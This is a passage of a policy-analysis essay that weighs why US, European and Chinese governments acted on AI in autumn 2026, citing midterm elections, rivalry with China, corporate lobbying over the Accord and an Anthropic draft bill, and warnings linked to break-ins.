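Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterm elections, when data centers were already unpopular with voters. An agreement with famous executives let him show concern without passing a law his industry allies opposed. The elections may better explain the later bills. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) appeared 16 days after the vote, when Democrats knew they would soon decide which bills get a hearing. But few voters had named AI as their main issue, so the result gave Democrats the power to pursue AI rules more than a mandate to do so.

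Brussels and Beijing also acted in the autumn, and neither had a midterm election, so American politics is unlikely to explain the whole international pattern. However, this comparison does not show whether governments were responding to the warnings or to the break-ins, because officials everywhere learned of both in the same order and within about two months.

Rivalry with China probably influenced the form of the American response more than its timing. The rivalry was just as strong in June as in September, so it cannot by itself explain the sudden change. But it helps explain why Trump chose a promise that companies can break over a rule that might slow them down.

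Lobbying had a similar effect. Besides Zuckerberg's draft of the Accord, lawmakers received a draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on October 16. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim favors strict rules, but other safety advocates also criticized the draft. The draft also fits poorly with Amodei's call, a month later, for legal speed limits on AI that builds AI.

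Lobbying and the warnings are compatible explanations, though. Companies seldom offer to restrain themselves unless someone asks them to. The warnings may have made some response necessary, while the companies made sure it was mild. The reporting on the Accord fits this account. It traces the text from a dinner conversation to Trump's signature, but omits the crucial detail of why Zuckerberg and Johnson were talking about AI safety that evening.

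Dated drafts, internal messages and testimony from participants could show whether the September warnings led to the Accord. An August drafting note that already proposed outside auditors would be strong evidence that they did not. A mid-September message about how to answer Coxon would be evidence that they did. Until such records appear, the break-ins best explain Europe's inquiries and the Accord's language about hacking. The warnings probably made Trump and the companies act sooner, since he went from "hoax" to a signed accord in 15 days. The evidence that the warnings produced the December bills is weaker, because those bills grew out of work that began before Coxon resigned, and an election gave them their best chance of passing.
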